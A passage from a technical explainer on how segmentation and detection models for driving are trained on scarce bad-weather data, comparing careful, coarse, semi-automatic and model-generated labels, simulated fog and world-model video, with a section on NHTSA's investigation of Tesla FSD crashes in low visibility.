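This experiment is better controlled than the HRNet one, because the clear-only version had also trained on pictures from ACDC's camera and Swiss roads. The remaining gap is therefore close to the effect of the weather itself. Real adverse images added 2 points in fog, about 4 at night and in rain, and between 5 and 6 in snow, whereas HRNet had gained 36 points in fog and 45 at night. The two sets of gains aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of test images alone can't explain a difference that large.

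Each point of improvement therefore now takes more labelling. If the second version used all 1,600 adverse training images, 5,280 hours of labelling added 3.2 points, or about 1,660 hours a point. For DeepLabv2, the same hours added 17.3 points over the Cityscapes version, or about 305 hours a point. A company that already uses a large pre-trained model has less reason to pay for ordinary foggy scenes, though the average doesn't show how the model performs on a distant pedestrian.

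Scores in the table can be compared reliably only within a column. Across each row, the model does better in fog than in clear weather, which can't be an effect of fog, so the foggy images must show easier scenes. Shapiro and colleagues trained an object detector on all the ACDC conditions and got an even stranger result, with an average precision of 53.0 percent in fog and 32.3 percent in clear weather. They call the fog scores unexpectedly high. The foggy images may have fewer labeled objects that are small and distant, either because the roads filmed were emptier or because nobody could see such objects well enough to label them.

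The validation set has only 100 foggy images. Shapiro and colleagues repeated each segmentation experiment ten times, which evens out random variation in training but not the effect of which 100 scenes are in the set. The 2-point gain in fog is therefore less certain than the larger gains in snow and at night.

The model still performed worst at night. Even with real night images in its training set, it scored 62.1 percent, almost 17 points below its score in clear weather.

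### Missing data and missing information

More labels can help a model only where the image contains something to recognise, and a black corner of a night scene may contain nothing. ACDC's masks of invalid regions can be used to estimate how much of a model's error falls in those regions.

Sakaridis and colleagues scored DeepLabv3+ in each condition with and without the true mask, which changes the model's answers in unreadable regions to "invalid". The difference between the two scores comes from errors in those regions. The last column divides this difference by the points the model lost without the mask (100 minus its score).

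| Condition | Normal score | Score with true mask | Share of lost points in unreadable regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.7 | 73.1 | 14% |
| Night | 59.2 | 67.1 | 19% |
| Rain | 73.5 | 75.0 | 6% |
| Snow | 70.5 | 72.0 | 5% |

About a fifth of the loss at night, and much less in rain and snow, comes from regions that a careful person couldn't read either. The rest comes from pixels that an annotator identified from the same image. For this network at least, a better model or more training data could in principle have corrected most of the errors.

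The division is rough because IoU doesn't add up across regions and the mask depends on how cautious the annotators were. The scores exclude pixels that annotators left blank, so the table understates how much the images fail to show. The shares also come from a 2018 network. Newer models have presumably eliminated many of the errors a person would have avoided, so unreadable regions should account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

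Extra labels can raise a model's score even where the image contains no information, because the model learns what is usually there. Suppose the dark strips along a road hide pavement 95 percent of the time and a pedestrian 5 percent of the time. If nothing visible distinguishes the two, a model trained on unlimited data would always predict pavement because it is more likely. The model would be right for 95 percent of the pixels and miss every pedestrian.

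Finding those pedestrians requires information from outside the image, which could come from earlier video frames, a longer exposure, stronger headlamps or another sensor. Without that information, the system can still detect that visibility is poor and slow down or warn the driver. Detecting poor visibility is a separate task for a model, and in one respect an easier one, because a white or saturated image is good evidence of fog or glare even if it hides the car ahead.

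Neither ACDC nor the Bosch study scores glare or wet roads separately, so the accuracy figures above leave out two of the conditions drivers meet most often. Crashes provide a different kind of evidence about glare.

### The investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. It relies only on cameras. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into the system after four reported crashes in reduced visibility.

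By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD in glare, fog or airborne dust, including a fatal one in November 2023 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). That day, the agency upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles, up from an estimated 2.4 million, and six more incidents that may be related (NHTSA, 2026). An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

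The alleged defect concerns FSD's "degradation detection system", the software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or FSD alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

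NHTSA faults the detection of poor visibility and the warning to the driver, but does not attribute the crashes to a lack of training data. The "labeling limitations" at Tesla mentioned in its summary concern the company's crash records rather than training data. These limitations prevented Tesla from uniformly identifying every crash in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period as a result.

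Tesla used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when it began moving to cameras alone and introduced the degradation detection system. It started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

In April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the loss of vision in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars. If the term means that the software reads the sensor's raw values instead of a processed picture, the method could preserve differences in brightness that processing discards, but it couldn't recover detail from a pixel that was already saturated.

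A visibility detector has to balance late warnings against false ones. Because poor visibility is rare, false detections can outnumber true ones, as they can in a search for foggy images. If visibility is poor in 0.5 percent of driving, and the detector recognises 95 percent of those moments but also reacts to 1 percent of the clear ones, two alerts in three are false. Drivers will soon ignore the alerts. The maker can raise the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss thinner fog and react later as fog thickens. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for its thresholds and its counts of true and false detections. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

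In the same letter, NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the visibility detector, and when Tesla expanded those sets. It requests ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the detector. The agency evidently considers a shortage of examples a possible problem, along with a badly chosen threshold and the limits of cameras without radar, on which it also requests documents.

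If Tesla did have too few examples, a lack of driving is unlikely to be the reason. In a post cited in the letter, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or roughly 200 million miles a day. If visibility is low for 0.5 percent of that, the fleet drives about a million low-visibility miles a day. Tesla concludes in the post that FSD can react safely to any situation, however rare, and NHTSA asks whether this matches what the system can do. The conclusion doesn't follow from the mileage, because a foggy mile improves a model only if the car keeps the footage, Tesla selects it and a person or program labels it.

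Nine crashes can't show how often FSD fails in fog or glare, because its mileage in those conditions isn't public. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but the request doesn't separate the miles by visibility.

The investigation was still open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of its questions, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include questions about individual crashes and photon counting, but not the one about training data, which Tesla still had to answer by 12 August.

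## Cheaper ways to produce labels

By the rough estimate above, Tesla's fleet drives about a million low-visibility miles a day. Labelling one image from each mile at ACDC's pace would take 3.3 million hours for every day of driving, or a year's work for about 1,800 people. Developers therefore use methods that reduce the manual work on each image.

### Rough outlines

The simplest saving is to let annotators draw carelessly. A coarse Cityscapes label takes 7 minutes instead of 90, but leaves the edges of each region blank. Das and colleagues compared what the same network, DeepLabv3+, learns from each kind of label:

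| Cityscapes labels | Images | Labelling hours | mIoU, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 50 | 75 | 37.2 |
| Coarse | 500 | 58 | 67.5 |
| Fine | 2,975 | 4,462 | 77.4 |
| Coarse | 8,000 | 933 | 77.5 |

Software fills in the edges that coarse labels leave blank. A network trained on the coarse labels predicts a label for each blank pixel six times, using normal and mirrored copies of the image at three sizes. The pixel gets a pseudo-label only if all six predictions agree and the network's confidence exceeds 0.9. The network then trains again on the fuller labels.

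The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of coarse labels. Unlike the network with fine labels, the network with coarse labels also trained on synthetic street images with exact edges, which took no time to label. At the smallest budget, mixing objects from those images into real ones added about 3 points, and a penalty for misplaced edges added another 3. Most of the 30-point difference probably comes from training on 500 streets instead of 50.

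With the largest budgets, the coarse labels gave about the same score for people (80.5 against 80.4 percent) but a lower one for pavement (78.2 against 84.5 percent). The edge of the pavement matters more for driving than the edge of a tree.

Coarse labels might save even more time in fog, where edges are faint and slow to draw. But an annotator with seven minutes per image will also skip a faint pedestrian at 80 m, and filling in edges can't recover an object that nobody marked. Das and colleagues tested the method only on Cityscapes and BDD100K, so its value in bad weather is unknown.

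### Boxes in a 3D model of the street

For *KITTI-360*, Liao, Xie and Geiger (2021) had annotators label scenes in 3D instead of drawing on images. Their car recorded German suburbs with cameras and laser scanners, and software merged the measurements from about 200 m of driving into a single point cloud. Annotators placed boxes and ellipsoids around the objects in this cloud and outlined the road from above. For a moving car, they set the box's size once and its position at a few moments, and the tool filled in the other positions.

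A program then labels the pixels of every image. It can give each pixel only the class of a box that the pixel's line of sight passes through, or sky if the line meets no box. To choose between overlapping boxes, it uses the output of a segmentation network, the nearby 3D points, and the labels of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.

Annotators needed about three hours for each stretch of 240 frames, or 45 seconds a frame, which is about a hundredth of the time a fine Cityscapes label takes. But frames from the same 200 m are nearly identical, and ACDC's rule of 50 m between images would keep only about four of them. The labour per distinct scene is therefore closer to 45 minutes, or half the time of a fine Cityscapes label.

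Liao and colleagues labelled 240 frames by hand to check the program's labels, which reached an mIoU of 81.2 percent on fixed parts of the scene and 63.5 percent on moving objects. Moving objects are harder to label because a slightly misplaced box smears the points of a moving car, and people change shape as they walk.

### Clicks and short phrases

With a promptable segmentation model, the annotator clicks on an object or draws a box around it, the model draws the outline, and the annotator corrects it with further clicks. The best-known series of these models began in 2023 with Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). The original SAM's outlines carry no class names, as *AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025) notes, so a person or another model has to supply them.

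*SAM 3* (2025) introduced a model that takes a short phrase such as "traffic light" and outlines every instance of it in an image. According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), the current version came out in March 2026 and mainly speeds up video processing.

In Meta's labelling operation, a model proposes outlines of the objects that match a phrase, and a checker decides whether each outline is good and whether any object is missing. People redraw only the failures. Meta later trained language models on the human checkers' decisions and gave those models much of the checking. By Meta's measurements, this more than doubled the whole operation's output.

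The average covers two very different cases. The combined system was about five times as fast as people alone when the phrase named something absent from the image, but only 36 percent faster when the object was present. People who label street scenes spend most of their time on objects that are present. If the smaller gain applied to ACDC and meant 36 percent more images an hour, labeling an image would take 2.4 hours instead of 3.3.

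SAM 3 can't simply replace human annotators, even in clear weather. Given only class names, it scored 65.2 percent mIoU on Cityscapes, about 15 points below HRNet trained on that dataset.

In bad weather, these models seem better at outlining an object than at finding it. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026) used SAM 2 alone to estimate the best possible outlines on real images, and measured an average IoU of 82.2 percent in fog and 74.8 percent at night. The best system that had to identify the object from a written question reached 40.6 percent in fog and 28.9 percent at night, though some of that gap comes from the difficulty of the questions. *PGE-SAM* (2026) reports an IoU of 92.3 percent for the original SAM on 554 real images of rain, fog, snow and varied lighting, but every object tested was prominent.

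SAM can also fail to outline objects in heavier weather. Ravindran, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Self-Driving Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, added strong artificial weather to 177 test images, and SAM often outlined nothing. An annotator who has spotted a faint cyclist can still save time by clicking on it for SAM to outline, but a person still has to find the cyclist first.

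### Labelling only the disputed pixels

RaidaR is a set of 58,542 rainy images from Vancouver, 5,000 of them with pixel-level labels. It includes road reflections and droplets on the lens, though the team discarded images that droplets had largely blocked. Jin, Fatemi and colleagues, in *RaidaR*, had four segmentation networks label each image and gave every candidate class ℓ at a pixel the score

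S_ℓ = Σ w_k M_k,ℓ

M_k,ℓ is 1 if network k chose the class and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_k are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each pixel kept its highest-scoring class if that score was above 0.7. Annotators labelled the other 24.8 percent of pixels by hand and checked the automatic labels for mistakes.

Jin and colleagues estimate that labelling with the networks' help is 10 to 20 times faster, taking 5 to 10 minutes an image instead of 45 to 90. In their timed experiment, it was only about six times faster. Five people labelled ten images from scratch in an average of 53.8 minutes an image, then labelled the same images with the networks' help in 8.6 minutes. The annotators also had an advantage in the second round because they already knew the images.

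Jin and colleagues checked the procedure's accuracy on 200 Cityscapes images and found that fewer than 2.1 percent of pixels differed from the original labels. Those images show clear weather, so the check doesn't cover rain. At least one of the four networks had also trained on Cityscapes. The team chose the weights that left the fewest pixels for people to label, which may not be the ones that produce the fewest errors.

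One result suggests that the finished labels kept some of the networks' biases. A network trained only on Cityscapes scored 70.3 percent on RaidaR, nearly as much as the same network trained on RaidaR (71.5). By contrast, training on rain improved DeepLabv3+'s score on ACDC's rainy images by more than 23 points. RaidaR's rain may just be easier to see through, or its labels may resemble what a Cityscapes network would have predicted anyway.

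The labels are still useful for training. Adding RaidaR to BDD100K's training images raised one network's score on BDD100K's hand-labelled rainy images from 67.2 to 70.6 percent. That network's predictions had not been used in the voting.

### A few labels and many unlabelled images

In semi-supervised training, people label a small set of images and a model labels the rest during training. In Das and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on 50 fine labels alone scored 37.2 percent. A semi-supervised method scored 62.0 percent using the same 50 labels and a pool of unlabelled images.

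Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherSeg*, describe a version for bad weather. A student network learns from the human labels in the usual way. A teacher network with the same structure follows the student slowly:

θ_T ← α·θ_T + (1 − α)·θ_S

θ_T and θ_S are the parameters of the teacher and the student, and α is typically 0.99, so each step moves the teacher 1 percent of the way towards the student. This smooths out the student's fluctuations. The teacher then produces pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images, and the student trains on those as well, with less weight than on human labels.

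WeatherSeg averages the predictions of two teachers, which its designers say halves the variance of the pseudo-labels. This holds only if the teachers' errors are unrelated. If each has variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Both teachers follow the same student, so ρ is probably high. At ρ = 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 5 percent. It does not correct a mistake that both teachers make every time, such as labelling thick fog as sky.

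### SAM 3 as the annotator in 25 driving scenarios

In a September 2026 study, Gohari and colleagues labelled training images without human labellers. They wanted to improve YOLOv8, an object detector fast enough to run in a car, by training it on labels from a model too slow to run in one. The labels are boxes around eight kinds of object, including cars, people and traffic lights, so the study provides no direct evidence about pixel-level labels.

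People labelled only the test images. The team took 30 images from each of the 25 combinations of route and condition, six from each camera, and drew boxes around every object they could identify that was larger than 20 by 20 pixels. They used the resulting 3,169 boxes on 750 images to compare three candidates, none of which had trained on the recordings: YOLOv8 itself, a large detector called Co-DETR, and SAM 3 prompted with 14 class names. The table gives average precision in percent, and its last three columns are averages over the four routes.

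| Condition | SAM 3, campus | SAM 3, highway | SAM 3, residential | SAM 3, rural | SAM 3, all | Co-DETR, all | YOLOv8, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 53.5 | 50.1 | 60.4 | 72.4 | 59.1 | 60.5 | 35.1 |
| Fog | 68.9 | 55.7 | 45.4 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 33.2 |
| Rain | 55.3 | 43.5 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 36.9 |
| Snow | 55.6 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 63.2 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 34.8 |
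| Low light | 46.1 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 39.6 |
| No light | 51.7 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

SAM 3 scored 49.6 percent in the 25th scenario, the campus in good light, which was lower than its score in fog on the same route. Thirty images are too few to rank individual scenarios reliably.

Co-DETR did slightly better in sun, rain and snow, but SAM 3 had the higher overall average (56.1 against 53.2 percent) because it did better in darkness. Gohari and colleagues therefore had SAM 3 label the other 155,600 or so images, and trained YOLOv8 further on its boxes. Nobody corrected those boxes by hand. Annotators would have needed about 1,300 hours, at the test images' average of 4.2 objects and 7 seconds a box.

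YOLOv8's average rose from 34.2 to 50.2 percent, closing about 73 percent of the gap to SAM 3. Its score rose from 16.8 to about 45.5 percent on the highway in fog, and from 27.0 to about 59.7 percent in direct sunlight on residential streets, where it nearly matched SAM 3. The sunlight result is one of the few published measurements for low sun.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to new roads. The team kept the test images out of training, but both sets came from recordings sampled at two frames a second, so the training set probably contains the frame half a second before many test images. YOLOv8 could have adapted to the cameras, the streets and even the particular cars. The team also did not train a version on human labels, which would have shown how much SAM 3's errors reduced accuracy.

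### Errors that pass from teacher to student

The main objection to these methods is that an automatic labeller errs most where human labels are scarcest. Gohari and colleagues' results support this for darkness but not for fog. SAM 3 scored higher in fog than in any other condition, although labelled foggy images are rarer than night ones. Its errors seem to depend more on how much is visible in the image than on how many labels exist. However, its fog score may be inflated, because the people who labelled the test images could draw boxes only around objects they could see.

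As with human labels, consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones. If the teacher misses 30 percent of pedestrians in fog, and those pedestrians look no different from the rest, the student will still label them all as pedestrians and outperform the teacher. But if the teacher misses everyone beyond 40 m, the student learns to ignore people at that distance, because training penalises it whenever it detects one.

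In one foggy campus image, the retrained YOLOv8 did not repeat SAM 3's false detection of a vehicle, and in a rainy rural image it corrected a vehicle's class. Overall, though, its detections closely matched SAM 3's. Das and colleagues tried repeated rounds of pseudo-labelling with five sizes of training set. The first round raised the score every time, but the second lowered it in three of the five cases, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, which they attribute to errors in the pseudo-labels.

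The usual protection against wrong labels is a confidence filter. WeatherSeg, for example, ignores every pixel for which the teachers' average confidence is 0.95 or lower. On fixed parts of the scene, Liao and colleagues' program labelled 93.1 percent of all pixels correctly, and 98.4 percent of the 70 percent with the highest confidence. Keeping only those 70 percent reduces errors from 6.9 percent of all pixels to 1.1 percent (0.7 × 1.6). The discarded 30 percent contained about five sixths of the errors, but four out of five discarded pixels had the right label.

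The pixels the filter discarded lay mostly at object edges and on distant buildings, and in fog they would include distant pedestrians. Suppose pedestrians fill 1 percent of the pixels in a set of foggy images, and the filter keeps 10 percent of their pixels and 90 percent of all others. Pedestrians' share of the training pixels then falls to 0.11 percent. The remaining labels are more accurate, but the student model gets few examples of what the foggy images were meant to teach. The filter also keeps wrong labels assigned with high confidence. RaidaR sends the doubtful pixels to a person instead, which keeps them in the training set.

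### Giving the labeller more than one image

An automatic labeller can use more than the foggy image, and it can take hours to produce labels, while the car must interpret what it sees in milliseconds. Like ACDC's annotators, the labeller could use a clear image of the same place. It could label the buildings, kerbs and signs in that image, then copy those labels to the foggy one.

Labels for people and vehicles that are hard to see could come from later video frames, when the car is closer. If a pedestrian is clearly visible at 20 m, a tracking program can follow them back through the video and label the grey smudge they made at 80 m. Merged laser scans work similarly for fixed objects. In KITTI-360, a wall that is too far away to return any laser points does return them as the car approaches, and the box drawn around those points also labels the wall in the earlier images.

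Each source has gaps. Lidar missed many people and vehicles in the foggy scenes of MUSES, and the 3D method was weakest on moving objects even in ordinary suburbs. The MUSES experiment with corrected labels suggests that extra information is useful, but in that experiment people used the information to label the images. A similar test with automatic labels in real fog would do the most to settle the objection.

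If a pedestrian is labeled from a later frame but leaves no trace in the foggy image, the student model learns to guess. To find such cases, the labeling program could also label the foggy image alone and flag the pixels where the two results differ, similar to ACDC's mask of invalid regions. A person would still have to check a sample, because the results may differ only because the program missed something visible in the foggy image.

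### What $20,000 buys

Suppose a team has $20,000 for foggy training images and pays annotators $20 an hour. It can spend 3.3 hours carefully labeling each image, use RaidaR's procedure at 8.6 minutes an image, or have a model do all the labeling at negligible cost. Collecting each scene also costs about $3.30 if the team follows fog forecasts, or $111 if it encounters fog by chance, at the rates assumed earlier.

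| Labels | Labour per image | Images, fog by forecast | Images, fog by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $66 | 290 | 113 |
| Semi-automatic | $2.87 | 3,240 | 176 |
| Automatic | $0 | 6,060 | 180 |

Each doubling of the labelled images added about 2 points with DeepLabv2. At that rate, 3,240 semi-automatic labels should beat 290 careful ones by about 7 points, minus any loss from labelling errors. Using 6,060 automatic labels instead would add less than 2 more points, and no person would check them. RaidaR's procedure therefore looks like the best choice, even if fog doubled the 8.6 minutes.

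If the team encounters fog only by chance, cheap labels hardly help. They raise the number of images from 113 to at most 180, which adds about 1.3 points, and a few systematic errors could cancel that gain. A team that has paid $111 for a scene should usually label it well. The rule of 2 points comes from an old network and few measurements, and large pre-trained models gain less from each label, which weakens the case for buying quantity.

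### Why test sets still need people

A team can tolerate some errors in training labels, but errors in test labels hide the failures it is looking for. If the teacher model also labels the test images, a student model that reproduces the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, gets a perfect score. A different labelling model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models trained on similar clear-weather images may miss the same pedestrian.

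Evaluations of these methods still used human annotators. For its main image test, *SAM 3* had three annotators label each phrase independently, and the model reached 74 percent of the estimated human score. KITTI-360's public benchmark is an exception because it scores models against the program's labels. It also gives uncertain pixels less weight, which is reasonable for suburban streets but would make faint pedestrians count less in a test for fog.

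A test set also has to be large enough. Gohari and colleagues' 30 images per scenario contain about 22 people on average. If a detector finds half of them, the 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus 21 percentage points, even if every person counts as an independent case. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 384 people, or about 510 images at the same density. Careful pixel-level labels for those images would cost about $34,000 at $20 an hour, more than the whole training budget in the example. Boxes would be far cheaper and are enough to count missed pedestrians, provided the annotators can check the later frames for people hidden by fog.

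## Training without real labelled images of the condition

A team with no labelled images of fog can add synthetic fog to labelled clear images. It can also use images from a simulator, have a generative model change the weather in a real video, or adapt a model to unlabelled foggy images. These methods avoid much of the labelling, but most of them still need real footage of the condition at some point.

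### Drawing fog onto clear images

Foggy Cityscapes is a copy of Cityscapes with simulated fog. A program applies the standard fog formula to each clear image, using an estimate of the distance to the scene at each pixel. Adding fog doesn't move anything in the image, so the original pixel-level labels still fit. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions with fog densities (β) of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m.

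Some methods train on simulated pairs of foggy and clear images because nobody can record the same moving traffic at the same moment in both conditions. Exact pairs make it possible to train a network to remove the fog. LiDSeg adds a small branch to a segmentation network, and during the first stage of training this branch also reconstructs the clear image from the foggy one. LiDSeg then removes the part that produces the reconstruction, so the finished model stays fast enough for a car.

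On the densest simulated fog, the standard DDRNet falls from 77.8 percent mIoU on clear Cityscapes to 56.1 percent, and the standard BiSeNetV2 falls from 69.1 to 54.2 percent. The LiDSeg versions lose less than 3 points.

Simulated fog has been less useful for real fog. When Sakaridis and colleagues tested models on ACDC's foggy images, one trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6 percent, while RefineNet, trained on the original clear images, scored 46.4 percent. A model that had also trained on unlabelled real fog from Zurich scored 51.2 percent, but models adapted to night scored about the same in fog, including one at 52.4 percent. Leta and colleagues report gains on two sets of real fog without training on real fog, though those sets have only 101 and 40 labelled images. Their 75.1 percent on ACDC doesn't count here because they tuned that model on ACDC's real labels.

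Camera noise may explain part of the difference. In real fog, an object's light weakens on its way to the camera, and the sensor then adds noise. In a rendered image, the noise was already in the clear photograph, so the program dims it along with everything else. The ratio of contrast to noise stays the same, apart from rounding, and a network can learn to restore the contrast. At 100 m and β = 0.02, 14 percent of the contrast remains, so restoring it in real fog would amplify the noise about seven times. A program could correct this mismatch by adding new noise after rendering the fog.

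Errors in the distance estimates are harder to fix. If a pixel on the edge of a pedestrian 10 m away is given the distance of a building 80 m away, its transmission at β = 0.02 drops from 0.82 to 0.20. Such errors along the pedestrian's outline produce a grey rim that real fog would never create. The formula also leaves sharp shadows and dry asphalt in the picture, and it doesn't add lit headlamps.

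### Simulators

A driving simulator computes each image from a 3D model of a town, so it can also output exact labels showing which object each pixel belongs to, at no extra cost. Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch used CARLA, an open-source simulator, to record the positions of all vehicles and pedestrians in a clear-weather scenario, then replay it in fog, in rain and at night. They also gave pedestrians, two-wheelers and larger vehicles an equal chance of appearing, which puts far more people and cyclists into the images than ordinary driving would.

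Simulated images don't look like photographs, and this difference is itself a domain shift. Shapiro and colleagues trained an object detector on real clear images from ACDC plus simulated images from CARLA. Its average precision on ACDC was 29.9 percent, compared with 32.5 percent when they replaced the CARLA images with clear images altered by simple filters. Building more realistic towns takes a lot of manual work, and CARLA has no built-in snow.

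Simulated images also show only the conditions that someone chooses to simulate. CARLA has a setting for the height of the sun, so low sun is easy to simulate. But the Bosch team kept the sun at least 30 degrees above the horizon in its daytime scenes and at least 45 degrees below it at night, so its simulated images contain no low sun.

### The Bosch pipeline

To make the simulated images more realistic, Shapiro and colleagues combined CARLA with two other kinds of model:

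1. CARLA renders the same scene in clear and in adverse conditions.
2. A diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, redraws the scene from its map of classes. A short phrase such as "super heavy fog" sets the weather. This step can also produce snow.
3. A program blends the redrawn image with CARLA's original and adjusts the colours to match one of 20 unlabelled ACDC images of the same weather.
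4. A translation network learns from the resulting pairs how to turn a clear image into an adverse one. Real clear images make up a tenth of its clear inputs.
5. The network converts ACDC's real clear images into fog, rain, snow and night. The converted images keep the labels of the originals.

The final training set for segmentation combined images from two shortened versions of the chain, one without the diffusion model and one without the translation network, with clear images altered by simple filters. The full chain wasn't used because the version without diffusion had scored higher in tests with an object detector, at 33.0 percent against 32.2. Real adverse images scored 36.4 percent.

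They then tuned the large pre-trained model REIN on this mixture. Overall mIoU on ACDC's validation images rose from 75.1 to 76.5 percent, while tuning on real adverse images raised it to 78.3. The mixture thus gave 44 percent of the overall gain from real data, but the results for individual conditions differ from that figure. The table shows the change in points compared with tuning on clear images alone.

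| Added to the clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filters | −0.2 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Simple filters and generated images | −0.1 | +0.3 | +2.7 | +0.9 | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Real adverse images | +2.1 | +3.7 | +4.3 | +5.6 | +0.3 | +3.2 |

The score rose most on clear images. Across the adverse images it rose only from 75.1 to 75.5 percent, and in fog it didn't improve. The night filter fades the colours, shifts them away from blue and darkens the picture. At night, the filters alone reached 60.6 percent, compared with 60.5 for the mixture of filtered and generated images. The generated images therefore seem to have added almost nothing in bad conditions.

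Shapiro and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images helped so much in clear weather because there were so many of them, but the reason isn't certain. Training on many altered copies of the same clear streets may have made the model less dependent on particular colours, which would help on other clear streets. But a converted image has the same cars and pedestrians in the same places as the original, while a real snowy image also shows new ones.

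Another of their experiments suggests that the generated weather helps mainly by adding variety. A detector trained on clear images plus synthetic night scored 48.4 percent on real fog, compared with 46.5 percent for one trained on clear images plus synthetic fog. Real images showed a similar pattern, with real snow helping more in fog than real fog did. ACDC has few foggy validation images, which may partly explain this.

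### World models and measured gains

A world model here is a large video generator that has learned how driving scenes look and move. NVIDIA released a set of them in 2025, and *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company uses them to make training data. A program takes a labelled recording and draws its lanes, signs and vehicle boxes as a simple line video. A language model rewrites the description of the scene for fog, snow, rain or another time of day. The world model then fills in the line video to match the new description, and a second model extends the front view to the other cameras. A vision-language model discards videos with visible flaws, about 3 percent of the total.

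Ren and colleagues tested the result on real recordings. They trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, either alone or with an equal number of altered or generated clips in each round of training. The F-score in the table is high only if a detector finds most of the lanes and reports few false ones.

| Training data | F-score, all | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips | 53.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
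| Real clips and simple filters | 54.6 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Real clips and generated clips | 56.6 | 50.6 | 57.2 | 58.1 |

These are real gains in the conditions that matter, and they are larger than those at Bosch. But simple filters provided about half of the improvement in rain and fog, and a third of it at night. The benefit also shrank as the amount of real data grew. Adding generated clips improved the lane score in fog by 9.4 percent with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4 percent with 20,000.

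In fog, using ten times as many real clips improved the object detector more than adding generated clips did. Generated clips raised its average precision from 26.5 to 30.8 percent, while the larger set of real clips raised it to 41.8 percent. Adding generated clips to that larger set brought it to 44.2 percent. More synthetic data didn't always help. With six cameras, adding one generated clip for every two real ones raised the score in fog slightly, but adding one for every real clip lowered it slightly.

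None of these tests involved semantic segmentation. The line video fixes the positions of lanes and boxes, so it supplies labels for those, but it doesn't determine the class of every pixel.

Other results show only what a generator can draw. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that changes the weather in existing driving videos, including tyre splashes and wiper movement. A vision-language model rated the realism of its output at 4.99 out of 5. The paper's main comparisons cover realism, smooth motion and how well the scene is preserved, but not whether training on the videos improves a perception model. NVIDIA's examples of a burning street and a moose in the snow show that its model follows instructions, but not that it improves a detector.

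### Where a generator learns about fog

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generators often do badly on extreme weather and accidents because their training videos contain so few examples. The perception models that generators are supposed to help have the same problem. A generator can't supply facts about fog that are missing from its training data unless its designers built them in. The fog formula avoids this problem because it contains the physics, at least in a simple form.

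Developers respond by collecting more video. According to Ren and colleagues, the driving company Wayve trained its GAIA-2 model on 14,000 hours of video. If 0.5 percent of that showed fog, the training data would include about 70 hours of fog, possibly from only a few dozen separate periods of fog. NVIDIA selected 20,000 hours from a larger collection to get the mix of weather and light it wanted. It therefore had to record rare weather and find it in an archive before its model could generate any.

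The last stage of training a generator can require only a small amount of real bad-weather data. Ning and colleagues started from an NVIDIA model and used 7,000 real two-second videos of rain, snow and fog, less than four hours in total. *AutoAWG* (2026) presents a similar system that learned from a few thousand ACDC images and several hundred nuScenes videos. Both systems show that a generator can use footage without pixel-level labels, and labelling is the expensive part for a company with a large archive. Neither shows that a team could do without real bad-weather data, since both learned from it.

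### Reflections and glare

Fog is the easiest of these conditions to synthesise because it depends mainly on distance. A reflection on a wet road depends on the whole scene. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, the water shows the street as a second camera 1.5 m below the surface would record it. Flipping the upper half of the picture upside down therefore gives the wrong result. If a lamp hangs at height h and distance d, and the camera is at height c, the reflection appears on the road at a distance of

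d·c / (h + c)

On a wet road, a lamp 6 m high and 40 m away is reflected 8 m in front of the car. To put reflections in the right places, a program needs the height and distance of every lamp, window and vehicle. Ripples and rough asphalt also smear the reflections.

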